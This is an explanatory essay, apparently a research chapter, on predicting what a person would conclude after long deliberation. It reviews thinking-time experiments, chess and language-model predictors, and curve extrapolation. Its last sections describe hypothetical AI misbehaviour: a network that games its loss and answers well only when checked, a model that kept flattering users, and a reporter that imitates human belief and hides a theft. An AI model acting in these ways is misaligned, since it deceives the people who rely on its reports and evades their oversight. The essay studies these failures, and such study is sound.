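No engine can score Ana's street plan. Her problem is closer to cases in which people have to weigh two considerations against each other. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) used short stories about rules in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*. In one story, Mary bans shoes from her house to keep it clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet follows the wording but defeats the purpose.

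The experiment had 359 participants. Some had to say within 4 seconds whether the person had violated the rule, and the others could not answer until 15 seconds had passed. The share who answered yes was as follows:

| What the person did | Within 4 seconds | After at least 15 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broke the wording and the purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Broke only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Broke only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
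| Broke neither | 7% | 6% |

The extra time made no real difference to the clear cases, but in the disputed ones people's answers moved towards the wording. The pattern held whether or not Flanagan and colleagues excluded participants who had ignored the instructions, so unlike the result about cooperation, it doesn't depend on that exclusion.

It is less certain that the extra time itself caused the difference, because people in the slower group also saw the whole story again and had to write a short explanation of their verdict. Writing an explanation may favour the wording of a rule, since quoting a sentence is easier than defending a feeling about what the rule is for. It is also uncertain how general the pattern is. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people either the original stories or closely matched new ones, with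 no time pressure. Unexpectedly, the wording had slightly less influence on verdicts in the new stories.

Courts don't always settle on the literal reading either. Flanagan and colleagues begin with Roderick Jones, an Australian who applied for Irish citizenship. The law required a year's "continuous residence", and in 2019 the High Court, using a dictionary, read this as ruling out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal found this too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel. Since different judges heard the appeal, the case can't show how more time changes one person's judgment. But anyone who had extended the trend toward literal readings between 4 and 15 seconds would have predicted the wrong final judgment.

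Reflection sometimes leaves a biased judgment unchanged. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders and a version of Kahneman and Tversky's epidemic problem in different wordings. Order and wording influenced the philosophers about as much as they influenced other academics. A short forced delay, with encouragement to think of other ways to describe the case, did not reduce the effects.

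A pause like that is a weak test of what 1,000 hours of thinking would do. More worryingly, philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions did no better, though they had presumably already spent many hours on them. They chose to spend those hours, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Still, their result is evidence that the wording of Ana's question would not automatically stop affecting her answer as she thought longer.

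The best-known evidence on deliberation that lasts days comes from deliberative polls. The organisers survey a sample of citizens, bring them together to read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Among those who attended, supporters of the two parties moved closer together on many policies and disliked each other less.

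These are large changes of opinion on subjects much like Ana's, so the poll is more relevant to her than the word lists are. But the weekend gave voters reading, experts and the company of strangers as well as time, so it is unclear how much of the change came from thinking longer. People who will give up a weekend for politics may also be unusually open to persuasion. And because the second questionnaire came at the end of the event, the poll didn't measure whether another month of thought would have moved the voters further in the same direction or back.

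### Four patterns of change

In the simplest pattern, answers settle. People soon reach their final level on word lists, and in Mary's house they need only 4 seconds to judge the guest who breaks both the wording and the purpose of the rule. For questions like these, a predictor can repeat the last answer it has. But a settled answer can still change when a person gets new evidence or uses a different method. Ana might give the same rating after 10 minutes as after 5 because she has run out of things to remember, then change it as soon as she opens a book. People can also settle on different answers depending on how they encountered the question, as the philosophers did.

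Other answers drift steadily in one direction. The disputed rule cases are the clearest example, at least between the two times tested, and chess players' moves also keep improving over several seconds. A predictor could extrapolate such a drift, but not far. Between 4 and 15 seconds, thinking time doubles nearly twice, and the share of people who call a wording-only case a violation rises by 15 points, or about 8 points per doubling. At that rate, everyone would call it a violation within five minutes. The rise must therefore slow at some point, but measurements at two times are not enough to tell when, or whether it will reverse.

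Reversals are harder to find because most of these experiments asked different people at different times and compared the averages. The rise from 52% to 67% could mean that 15% of people would change from no to yes and nobody would change the other way. It could also mean that all of the 48% who say no at first would change to yes, while 33% would change from yes to no. The averages would be the same, but 81% of people would reverse their verdicts. Predicting Ana's answers requires knowing which of these is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers need the same person's answers to the same question at several times, which Evans and colleagues collected in their 2018 study.

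People are likely to reverse their answers to some kinds of question. In the short puzzles with tempting wrong answers that Ambardekar discusses, people who think again may replace their first answer completely. A single fact learned late can also reverse someone's answer to a policy question, such as a traffic count showing that most of the diverted cars would pass a school.

The fourth pattern is that people grow more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a patient's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five possible answers. From the first instalment to the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, hardly better than guessing, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Oskamp varied how much they read, not how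 long they thought, but 1,000 hours of research would also be mostly reading.

In the stock task, by contrast, thinking longer made people more accurate but no more confident. One likely reason is that every forecast in that task was relevant to the choice, and participants could see how much weight to give each one. A life story contains many details that seem to matter, with no indication of which ones do. Ana's research would probably be more like the life story than the four forecasts. If her answers became firmer as she read, a predictor might correctly forecast a firm rating at 1,000 hours, but that firmness would not be evidence that she was right about the traffic.

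All of this evidence comes from thinking times far shorter than the target. The third column of the table gives the extrapolation ratio for someone whose data stopped at the same thinking time as the study's.

| Study | Longest thinking time | Ratio to 1,000 hours | Doublings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Signal experiments described by Franck and Wagers | about 3 seconds | 1,200,000 | 20.2 |
| Dziwniel and Lu | 4.5 seconds (average with ample time) | 800,000 | 19.6 |
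| Forst and Glöckner | 9.2 seconds (average of the slower group) | 390,000 | 18.6 |
| Bouwmeester's replication | at least 10 seconds | 360,000 | 18.5 |
| Flanagan and colleagues | at least 15 seconds | 240,000 | 17.9 |
| Anderson and colleagues | under 3 minutes (the whole game) | 20,000 | 14.3 |
| Fishkin, Siu and colleagues | a long weekend, perhaps 20 hours | 50 | 5.6 |

The poll comes closest to long deliberation by a wide margin, but it took only two measurements, before and after the weekend. Thinking time doubles about 12 times between the 15-second delay and the weekend. None of these studies assigned people a time in that range, which includes the minutes and hours in which Ana would start to look things up.

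## Collecting timed answers and training the predictor

The predictor has to learn from answers the same person gave to the same question after different amounts of thinking time, and ordinary records rarely contain these. For example, someone reviewing an academic paper submits a verdict without recording how long it took or what her first impression was. Evans and colleagues therefore collected their own data. They later called it problematic, but their project is still the most direct attempt to build a predictor of this kind.

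### Two tasks and three time limits

The team wanted questions on which quick guesses would be somewhat accurate and more work would improve them. One task used Fermi comparisons, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates. Participants, who were not allowed to look anything up, judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. For example, does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg? Is the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, less than 15,000,000? Someone who works out that the angle is more than 100 degrees, and recalls that Moscow has over ten million people, can see that the product exceeds a billion.

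In the fact-checking task, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. One statement was a senator's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 jobs since the stimulus package. The correct answers came from PolitiFact, a website where professional fact-checkers rate such statements.

Participants answered with a probability from 0 to 1 and tried to minimize its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Someone who answers 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

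Participants answered each question three times. On Fermi comparisons, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, then 60 more to revise it, then another 180, for a total of up to 255 seconds. When fact-checking political statements, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or up to eight minutes in total. They could stop early, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or hopeless question might take 30 seconds or less.

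The team collected about 25,000 answers from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The data cover 2,379 Fermi comparisons and 1,769 political statements. Many people soon gave up, and the median participant in each task answered only five questions. Ought has published the data and the code.

### What extra time did in the pilot

Evans presented a pilot study in 2017, with 500 questions for each task and 250 participants hired through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The four time limits, counted from the start of the question, were 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for Fermi comparisons and 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for fact-checking. The table gives the share of questions that the participants' averaged answers got right.

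| Task | Always giving the commoner answer | Quickest answers | Slowest answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fermi comparisons | 51% | 59% | 79% |
| Fact-checking | 52% | 56% | 65% |

More time improved people's answers on both tasks, but their squared error on fact-checking grew because their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Suppose someone is right 56% of the time and always 60% sure. Her average squared error, which determines her bonus, is 0.56 × 0.4² + 0.44 × 0.6² ≈ 0.25. After some research she is right 65% of the time but always 90% sure, and her error rises to 0.65 × 0.1² + 0.35 × 0.9² = 0.29. A predictor of her answers should reproduce this overconfidence.

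People also changed their minds less often in later periods. On fact-checking, 12% of answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Opinions may have been settling, but most participants used much less time than they had, so the last period usually added less than six minutes of thought. Very different curves for longer times would therefore fit the pilot's figures equally well.

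### Predicting the slow answer

In the 2018 report, algorithms predicted the slow answers and were scored by mean squared error. For each answer in the test set, the team removed the same person's medium answer to that question from the training data, and usually the fast one too.

Slow answers take a long time to collect, so the team also wanted to know how few were enough for training. To test this, it hid, or masked, most of the slow answers in the training data. Under heavy masking, the training data included all three answers for only 3% of question-person pairs, the fast and medium answers for another 7%, and at most the fast answer for the remaining 90%. This left fewer than 190 slow answers for Fermi comparisons.

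Two simple methods, collaborative filtering and linear regression, did best. Film websites use collaborative filtering to predict a viewer's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The version that worked best describes each person and each question with a few hidden numbers, then combines them to predict the answer. The team treated "Ana after 15 seconds" and "Ana after 255 seconds" as two different people. The linear regression pooled everybody's answers to a question and fitted straight lines to how they changed over time. It didn't use the wording of the question or the identity of the person answering.

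| Method (mean squared error) | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Fact-checking, heavy masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Neural network version of collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.129 |
| Linear regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Best simple collaborative filtering | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Baseline that knew the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 |

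With heavy masking, the best methods improved only modestly on always predicting 50%. The square root of the error, a rough measure of a typical miss, fell from 37 percentage points to 33 on Fermi comparisons and from 37 to 36 on fact-checking. But masking did limited damage. On Fermi comparisons, linear regression kept 60% of its advantage over the 50% prediction even after losing 97% of the slow answers, which supports Evans's hope that quick answers can replace many slow ones.

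The baseline in the last row used the truth of each statement to predict its slow answer, giving the average for true statements or the average for false ones. Without masking, linear regression beat this baseline even though it wasn't given the truth. Other people's answers to a question can show that it misleads nearly everyone, which the correct answer alone does not. A cruder baseline, which assumed that everyone would find the truth and be certain of it, had an error of 0.216, far worse than always predicting 50%. Predicting what people conclude is therefore a different task from predicting what is true, even for factual questions such as the weight of a whale.

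These results don't show how well the predictor extrapolates beyond the training limit. The training data always included some slow answers, and the test used the same slow time, so the extrapolation ratio was 1. Extrapolating from eight minutes to Ana's 1,000 hours would mean a ratio of 7,500, or nearly 13 doublings.

Most of the methods could not do this. Collaborative filtering would treat "Ana after 1,000 hours" as a new person with no answers, so it would have no hidden numbers for her. One can extend a straight line to any time, but a probability that rises by 0.1 at each step soon exceeds 1.

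### Why the data disappointed

Evans and colleagues blamed the data more than the algorithms. Fast and slow answers were too similar, because a few minutes made less difference than the team had hoped. They recommend tasks that need more research and on which every bit of extra work slightly improves the answer. People won't do extra work that is unlikely to help unless they are paid a lot.

It was also hard to tell participants apart. The team ranked people by their accuracy on a random half of the data, then looked at the other half, and found that the best two-thirds might all have been equally good. This matters for the proposal because a predictor that cannot distinguish Ana from other councillors will give her the average councillor's answer. The team suggests collecting many more answers from each person and asking for something more informative than a probability. Many of the probabilities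 were close to 50% or certainty, so the team could learn little from them about how people's thinking differed.

The algorithms learned almost nothing from the questions. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of the time (programs trained on large amounts of text) tended to memorise the examples. The methods that worked relied on other people's answers to the same question, so they could not predict answers to questions that nobody had considered. An AI system that chooses among actions would constantly need to predict answers to such questions.

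The team had also started on a task much closer to Ana's, in which researchers rated how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work. The only correct answer is the researcher's own opinion. Too few volunteers took part to give usable results.

### Thinking as a search that stops early

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people choose imperfectly because they stop thinking too soon. They model thought as a search that could stop after any number of steps, and call the number of steps, β, the person's inference budget. They infer β from people's choices because it can't be observed directly. Most models of imperfect choice instead assume that people make random slips, picking the best option most often and worse options less often. In those models, more time would simply mean fewer slips.

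The predicted probability that a person chooses action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ p(β) × π(a | s, β),

where p(β) is the probability that she searches for β steps, π(a | s, β) is the probability that a search of that length ends in choosing a, and the sum runs over all possible budgets. Suppose a chess player searches for 10 steps with probability 0.7 and for 100 steps with probability 0.3. A short search makes her capture a pawn with probability 0.8, but a longer one usually reveals a trap and lowers this to 0.2. The model predicts the capture with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A search of 100 steps passes through all the shorter ones on the way, so considering every budget takes hardly more computing than considering the longest.

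Jacob and colleagues first simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze. Their method inferred these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model that treated mistakes as random slips. This was a favourable test, because the simulated agents searched the way the method assumed.

They then applied the method to human chess games, using a search that spends more steps on promising continuations. The inferred budgets of search steps grew with the time allowed, from games estimated to last under 29 seconds to games of 25 minutes or more. But inferring the budgets improved the predictions only slightly. With a separate distribution of budgets for each game format, the method predicted 44.15% of moves, compared with 43.64% when it assumed 100 steps for everyone and 42.06% with no search.

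Here a developer can easily set the thinking time beyond the data by letting the search run for a million steps, but somebody first has to decide how many steps correspond to an hour. Jacob and colleagues fitted each format separately, so they have no formula for extrapolating from 25 minutes to 1,000 hours.

A longer search also uses the same measure of success. In the chess model, a network trained on human games estimates how promising each position is, and extra search steps only work out the consequences of those estimates. A player with a month to study might revise the estimates themselves. Similarly, Ana might change her mind about what a town centre is for, and a search for the plan that best serves her present aims would miss that change.

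### Chess models that predict pondering time

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a model trained on 91 million online games. For each position it predicts the human player's move, how many seconds the player will take, and who will win. Its predicted times correlate fairly well with the real ones (0.697, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), though they tend to be too short.

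Allie therefore predicts thinking time, whereas Ana's predictor needs it as an input. Allie also uses the predicted time to set the amount of search, examining more continuations where a person would think for longer. Against opponents rated around 2,500, roughly grandmaster level, this version played at a strength of 2,528. A version that searched equally at every move reached 2,318, and a version without search reached 2,136. So computer search can replace some human thought in terms of playing strength.

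It is less clear that search predicts what a particular person would have thought. Allie's top choice matched the human move 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it, although search helped more among players rated 2,300 and above. Two players can be equally strong and still choose different moves. Giving Allie an hour's worth of search would probably make it play better, but wouldn't show that it had found the move its opponent would choose after an hour.

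Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on blitz games, in which each player has about three to five minutes for all her moves. They left slower games to future work because most online games are fast and there is much less data on slow ones.

Other chess models take time as an input. The model by Dziwniel and Lu blundered less when given clock readings that showed plenty of time. In severe time trouble, a version without the clock input predicted moves about 0.15 pawns better than the ones people played, compared with 0.014 pawns for the version with it. *Otter* (2026) adds the game format and clock pressure to a model that already takes the last 20 moves as input, and predicts another 2.38% of moves correctly, with gains at every skill level. A developer could enter 1,000 hours into either model, but there would be no reason to trust the output, because the training data come from games in which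 people usually move within seconds.

*Matilda* (2026) uses search differently. A model trained on human games proposes likely moves, and a second model learns to reorder them using a chess engine's findings. A predictor of Ana's rating could work similarly. An AI system would research the street plan and estimate the traffic, and the predictor would learn how much such findings change the ratings of people like her. It would have to learn this from people who had time to find some of the same facts themselves.

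### Language models trained on human choices

Language models, unlike chess models, can read a plan to close a street. The best-known attempt to turn one into a general predictor of human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built from Meta's language model Llama and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then added parameters equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's own and trained them to predict the participants' responses.

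Centaur assigned an average probability of 64% (a geometric mean) to the choices that new participants made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also beat Llama when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task, or switched to logic problems, which they had kept out of the training data. This addresses part of what went wrong in 2018, because Centaur can use the wording of a question that no participant has answered.

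Centaur's training objective does not include how long people think. Binz and colleagues looked at time only after training, using Hick's law, by which people take longer to choose when they are less certain what to do. The law implies a slower answer when Centaur gives two buttons equal chances of being chosen than when it gives one of them a 95% chance. Response times estimated this way accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million real response times, compared with 75% for estimates based on Llama.

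*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that this follows from the training. By Hick's law, a model that perfectly matched people's choice probabilities would also match their response times, without containing any more information about how they think. In any case, the result concerns how long people choose to take, so it doesn't show what they would answer if given more time.

A developer could still try writing "You have 1,000 hours" into the instructions. This would work only if Centaur used the instructions correctly, and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that it does. On four tasks, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur did worse than with the original instructions, but it still predicted the participants' real choices better than specialised psychological models did. Liu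 and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

The result with the false order has a more charitable explanation. The text still showed a participant pressing other buttons, so a good predictor should expect her to keep ignoring the order. But a record of Ana's short deliberations would raise the same problem. If Centaur mostly continues the pattern of her earlier answers, changing a number in the instructions may have little effect.

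The horizon task includes a similar number, the count of choices a person has left. People choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, and explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur simulate whole sessions, feeding its own choices back to it in place of a real person's. It did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, even though this task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and found human-like scores and exploration. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be correct. The disagreement matters because a predictor of long deliberation would depend on the same kind of instruction.

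Namazova and colleagues also used a task in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted each next choice well when it was given the earlier ones. When it ran on its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched at all. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. A rule such as "repeat the previous choice" explains the contrast, since it is wrong only on the few trials where the choice changes. A predictor of Ana's 1,000-hour rating won't have her 999-hour rating, so being able to predict her next answer from her last one would help little.

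*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the broader criticism that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. This may not matter for a predictor that only has to work within the range of its data. Outside that range, a known mechanism would be one of the few reasons to expect a pattern to continue.

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, have since proposed such a mechanism. Their model stores its prediction errors as memories, then retrieves or forgets them depending on the context. They fitted it to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted choices better than black-box models and, when simulated, reproduced 75% of the behavioural effects reported in those experiments. That is a good answer to both complaints about Centaur. However, the mechanism describes how people learn from one event to the next, and someone who thinks longer about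 a single question may get no feedback to learn from.

*Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses the problem of telling people apart. Its model uses a record of what one person did in one experiment to predict what the same person will do in a different one, and it does this better than Centaur. The same format would suit timed answers. The first record could contain Ana's 10-minute ratings of several plans, and the second her three-hour ratings. A developer could train the model on many such pairs from other people. Predicting 1,000-hour ratings would still mean predicting a kind of record that was absent from the training data.

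### Choosing which answers to collect

Anyone starting again would have to decide how far apart to set the time limits. In the projects by Evans and colleagues, each limit was usually three to five times as long as the last. Repeatedly quadrupling the eight-minute limit gives 32 minutes, then about 2 hours, 8.5 hours and 34 hours. These new limits would begin to fill the gap between the short experiments and the weekend-long poll.

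Answers quickly become expensive as the time limit grows. Suppose a developer can pay for 4,000 hours of work, about two years of one person's time, and spends 1,000 hours on each of four time limits, each 16 times the previous one.

| Time limit | Answers for 1,000 hours of work |
|---|---:|
| 30 seconds | 120,000 |
| 8 minutes | 7,500 |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 469 |
| 34 hours 8 minutes | 29 |

Because the target is also 1,000 hours, each figure in the right-hand column equals the extrapolation ratio from that row. The developer can bring the training limit within a factor of 29 of the target, but can then collect only 29 answers at that limit. If all 29 came from Ana, she would have to work for half a year. If they came from 29 other people, the developer would need evidence that Ana changes her mind in ways similar to theirs.

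In the pilot, Evans compared two ways to spend the same budget on human answers. One bought 9.8 of the quickest answers for every slower one, and the other bought 2.3. Models trained on the second set made better predictions. With only 500 questions per task, the pilot can't establish the best ratio, but it suggests that buying almost only the quickest answers is a mistake. The later masking results show that even a few slow answers can improve predictions a lot.

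Asking the same person repeatedly costs less than recruiting new people for every time limit, because each slow answer comes with that person's earlier answers. It also shows who changed their mind. But participants who know that more time is coming may give little thought to their first answer, or may stick to it later to stay consistent. A developer could check for this by giving some randomly chosen people only the longest limit and comparing their answers with those of people who also answered earlier.

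The records should contain both the time each person was allowed and the time she used. These often differ in the Oxford and Ought data. The time allowed is the safer value for T because the developer can assign it at random, whereas people choose how much time they use and spend longer on hard questions.

How people are paid also affects their answers. Evans and colleagues struggled to find a payment scheme that made people try hard on Fermi comparisons without tempting them to look up the answers, and used volunteers for the main study instead. Questions like Ana's have no correct answer to reward, and hourly pay would reward people for their time whether or not they thought about the question.

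Recording how people reach their answers may matter more than any of this. Two councillors can both give a rating of 0.55 after 10 minutes, one because she has weighed everything she knows and the other because she is halfway through a list of things to check. The second is much more likely to change her rating. Evans suggested recording people's notes and web searches, so that a model could learn to predict slow answers even without quick ones. In chess, *Otter* gained 5.24 percentage points of accuracy from being given the previous 20 moves, over twice what it gained when the clock was then added. This suggests that what someone has just been doing can be more informative than how much time she has, although chess moves aren't steps of reasoning.

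Having to write down reasons can change a person's answer, which may explain the literal verdicts in the experiment about house rules. Detailed records can also be too long for a model to process. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained compact versions of Centaur on the same experiments, and one model's limit of 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) cut off nearly 40% of the trials. Notes from 34 hours of research would be far longer, and a developer who shortens them has to guess which details will later change the person's mind.

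The same work recommends starting from a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Developers usually train language models further to be helpful assistants, and there is evidence that this makes them less accurate at modelling human behaviour. An assistant may give a careful expert's answer when the task is to predict Ana's.

With records of this kind, a developer could train a model to predict the next step of a deliberation instead of its final answer. The model would predict what Ana looks up, then how she interprets it, then what she looks up next, and T would become the number of steps. The developer could run the model for any number of steps. After the first few, though, it would be relying entirely on its own earlier predictions, as Centaur was when it failed to switch.

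## Why a good fit at short times leaves the long answer open

Two predictors can match Ana's answers equally well up to the training limit and still disagree about her 1,000-hour rating. Arithmetic shows that this happens easily even with simple curves, and a neural network can learn far stranger rules.

### Three curves through two points

In Evans's pilot, accuracy on Fermi comparisons rose from 59% at the 5-second limit to 79% at the 320-second limit. The three curves below all pass through these two points. They are illustrations, not fits to the pilot's data, because two points can't determine a curve's shape.

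Let t be the time limit in seconds. Going from 5 to 320 seconds multiplies t by 64, which is six doublings.

- Ceiling: accuracy climbs towards 80%. It is 21 points short of that at 5 seconds and 1 point short at 320. If the gap shrinks by the same fraction every second, accuracy = 80 − 21 × exp(−k(t − 5)), and a gap of 1 at 320 seconds requires k = ln 21 / 315 ≈ 0.0097.
- Power law: the share of wrong answers falls from 41% to 21%. If every doubling of time cuts it by the same fraction, error = 41 × (t/5)^(−a), with a = ln(41/21) / ln 64 ≈ 0.161. Each doubling then removes about a tenth of the remaining errors.
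- Logarithm: every doubling adds the same number of points. Six doublings add 20 points, so accuracy = 59 + (20/6) × log₂(t/5).

| Time | Ceiling | Power law | Logarithm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 seconds | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 20 seconds | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| 80 seconds | 70% | 74% | 72% |
| 320 seconds | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 5.7 hours | 80% | 89% | 99% |
| 1,000 hours | 80% | 95% | impossible (124%) |

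Going from 320 seconds to 5.7 hours takes another six doublings. Under the power law, the error shrinks by the same factor as before, from 21% to 21 × 21/41 ≈ 11%. Under the logarithm, accuracy rises by another 20 points, which leaves an error of about 1%. The logarithm passes 100% accuracy after about seven hours, so it can't hold forever, but it could still be right for the first few hours.

Measuring accuracy at times in between could help tell the curves apart. At 20 seconds, the ceiling and the power law differ by about 5 points. With about 700 questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about a third of that difference, which is enough to distinguish them. The power law and the logarithm differ by only about 1.5 points at 20 seconds and at 80, so distinguishing them equally well would take around 9,000 questions, compared with the 500 in the pilot.

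Even 9,000 questions help only if the right curve is among the candidates. Suppose the power law is true, but a developer assumes that accuracy has a ceiling and uses the data to estimate its height. The best-fitting curve of this kind is within 2 points of the power law's values at 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds, and it levels off at about 78%. Collecting more answers at those four times would make the developer more confident in the 78%, although the true accuracy at 5.7 hours is 89%. If the developer had assumed a power law instead, an error of one point in the measurement at 320 seconds would shift the prediction for 5.7 hours by only about one point.

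With enough data, a careful developer would notice the misfit and give up the ceiling. But some wrong curves fit perfectly up to 320 seconds, however much data there is. One follows the power law until then and stays at 79% afterward. To reject it, the developer has to argue that a sudden stop at exactly the training limit would be a strange coincidence. This is a good argument about people, who don't know where the data end, but a much weaker one about a network that learned from those data.

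### Rules that a network could learn

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses how people might safely use language models as predictors of the world. It argues that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, its behaviour outside the training distribution could be arbitrary. To say more, we need some idea of what it might have learned. Several rules would match Ana's ratings up to 10 minutes but could give quite different ratings at 1,000 hours.

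The developer hopes for a network that reproduces Ana's reasoning one step at a time, with T setting the number of steps. If 10 minutes correspond to 100,000 steps, 1,000 hours correspond to 600 million. This can work when the later steps are the same kind as the earlier ones. Someone who learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can multiply twenty-digit numbers, because the work repeats the same few operations more times. But Ana's later hours would include kinds of work that hardly occur in the first 10 minutes.

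A much simpler rule is to use T or 10 minutes, whichever is shorter. During training T never exceeds 10 minutes, so this cap never affects an answer and the training loss can't penalise it. A network that learned this rule would repeat Ana's 10-minute rating of 0.55 at 1,000 hours, which would be right only if her opinion had settled by 10 minutes.

If Ana gives reasons along with her rating, a network could also learn that slower answers are longer, mention more sources and contain more qualifications. Asked for her answer after 1,000 hours, it could write a long, well-sourced and carefully qualified report that reaches the 10-minute conclusion. A prompt can easily change what a text claims to be. Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When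 they presented the document as a technical report from a research centre, it wrote that the report contained a full solution. They point out that this gave them a text claiming to solve the problem, but did not show whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it.

Where people's errors shrink with time, the network can use another rule, representing each answer as its own estimate plus an error that shrinks as T grows. By 1,000 hours the error is gone, and the network gives its own estimate as its prediction of Ana's answer. On the number of diverted cars, this might be more accurate than anything Ana would say. But she could still be wrong about the cars after 1,000 hours, and on the value of a quiet street, the network's estimate would reflect the people who wrote its training text rather than her.

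The most troubling possibility is a network that answers well only when it predicts that somebody will check. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes this as gaming the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Such a network matches Ana's answers because doing so lowers the loss. It could easily identify a request for her 1,000-hour rating as one that nobody can score, so we could not infer its answer to that request from its accuracy at 10 minutes. This rule demands more than the others because the network has to represent its own training as well as Ana.

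When several rules fit equally well, which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that networks tend to learn simple functions first. But how simple a function is for a network depends on what the network already contains. A cap on T is simple for almost any network. Simulating more of Ana's reasoning might be nearly as simple for a network that has already learned how people reason, but very complicated for one that hasn't.

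Harris and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the proposal. Their method labels each training example with the quality of the evaluation behind it. The user then asks for an answer that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in training, much as a developer might ask for a longer T. In one task, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It earned a reward of 1 for catching a wrong answer and s for approving one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and the label described its size. The researchers then set the label to zero to represent an evaluator who gives no reward for flattery.

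They repeated the training nine times, changing only the random seed. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in three it kept flattering the user. Average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without labels. So the same method and the same kind of data can produce models that behave very differently when given a label outside the training range.

The three failures were probably not perfect fits, though, because following the label earned more reward during training. If s was spread evenly, always approving wrong answers and always catching them each earned an average reward of 1, while catching them when s was below 1 and approving them when s was above 1 earned 1.125. The task was also an easy case of extrapolation. Catching wrong answers is the best policy for every s between 0.5 and 1, so at s = 0 the model only had to keep doing what it did at 0.5.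 By contrast, if Ana changes her mind in the third month, the predictor has to output an answer unlike any of her answers in its data.

### Honest answers and predicted human answers

Christiano's post is mainly about a related choice between two rules. In its example, an AI system makes money for its owner and also answers questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the owner's account. The developer trains it on questions that people can answer reliably. The system could fit this data by answering honestly, which means translating its information about the world into ordinary language, or by predicting how a human would answer. The two rules agree on the training questions but give different answers to questions that no human could have answered unaided.

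*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the best-known version of the problem. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show. Developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on incidents simple enough for people to judge with confidence.

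A reporter could learn to be what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which restates the system's picture of the room in human terms. It could instead learn to be a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. As long as people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training and have the same loss. A single labelling mistake gives the simulator the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

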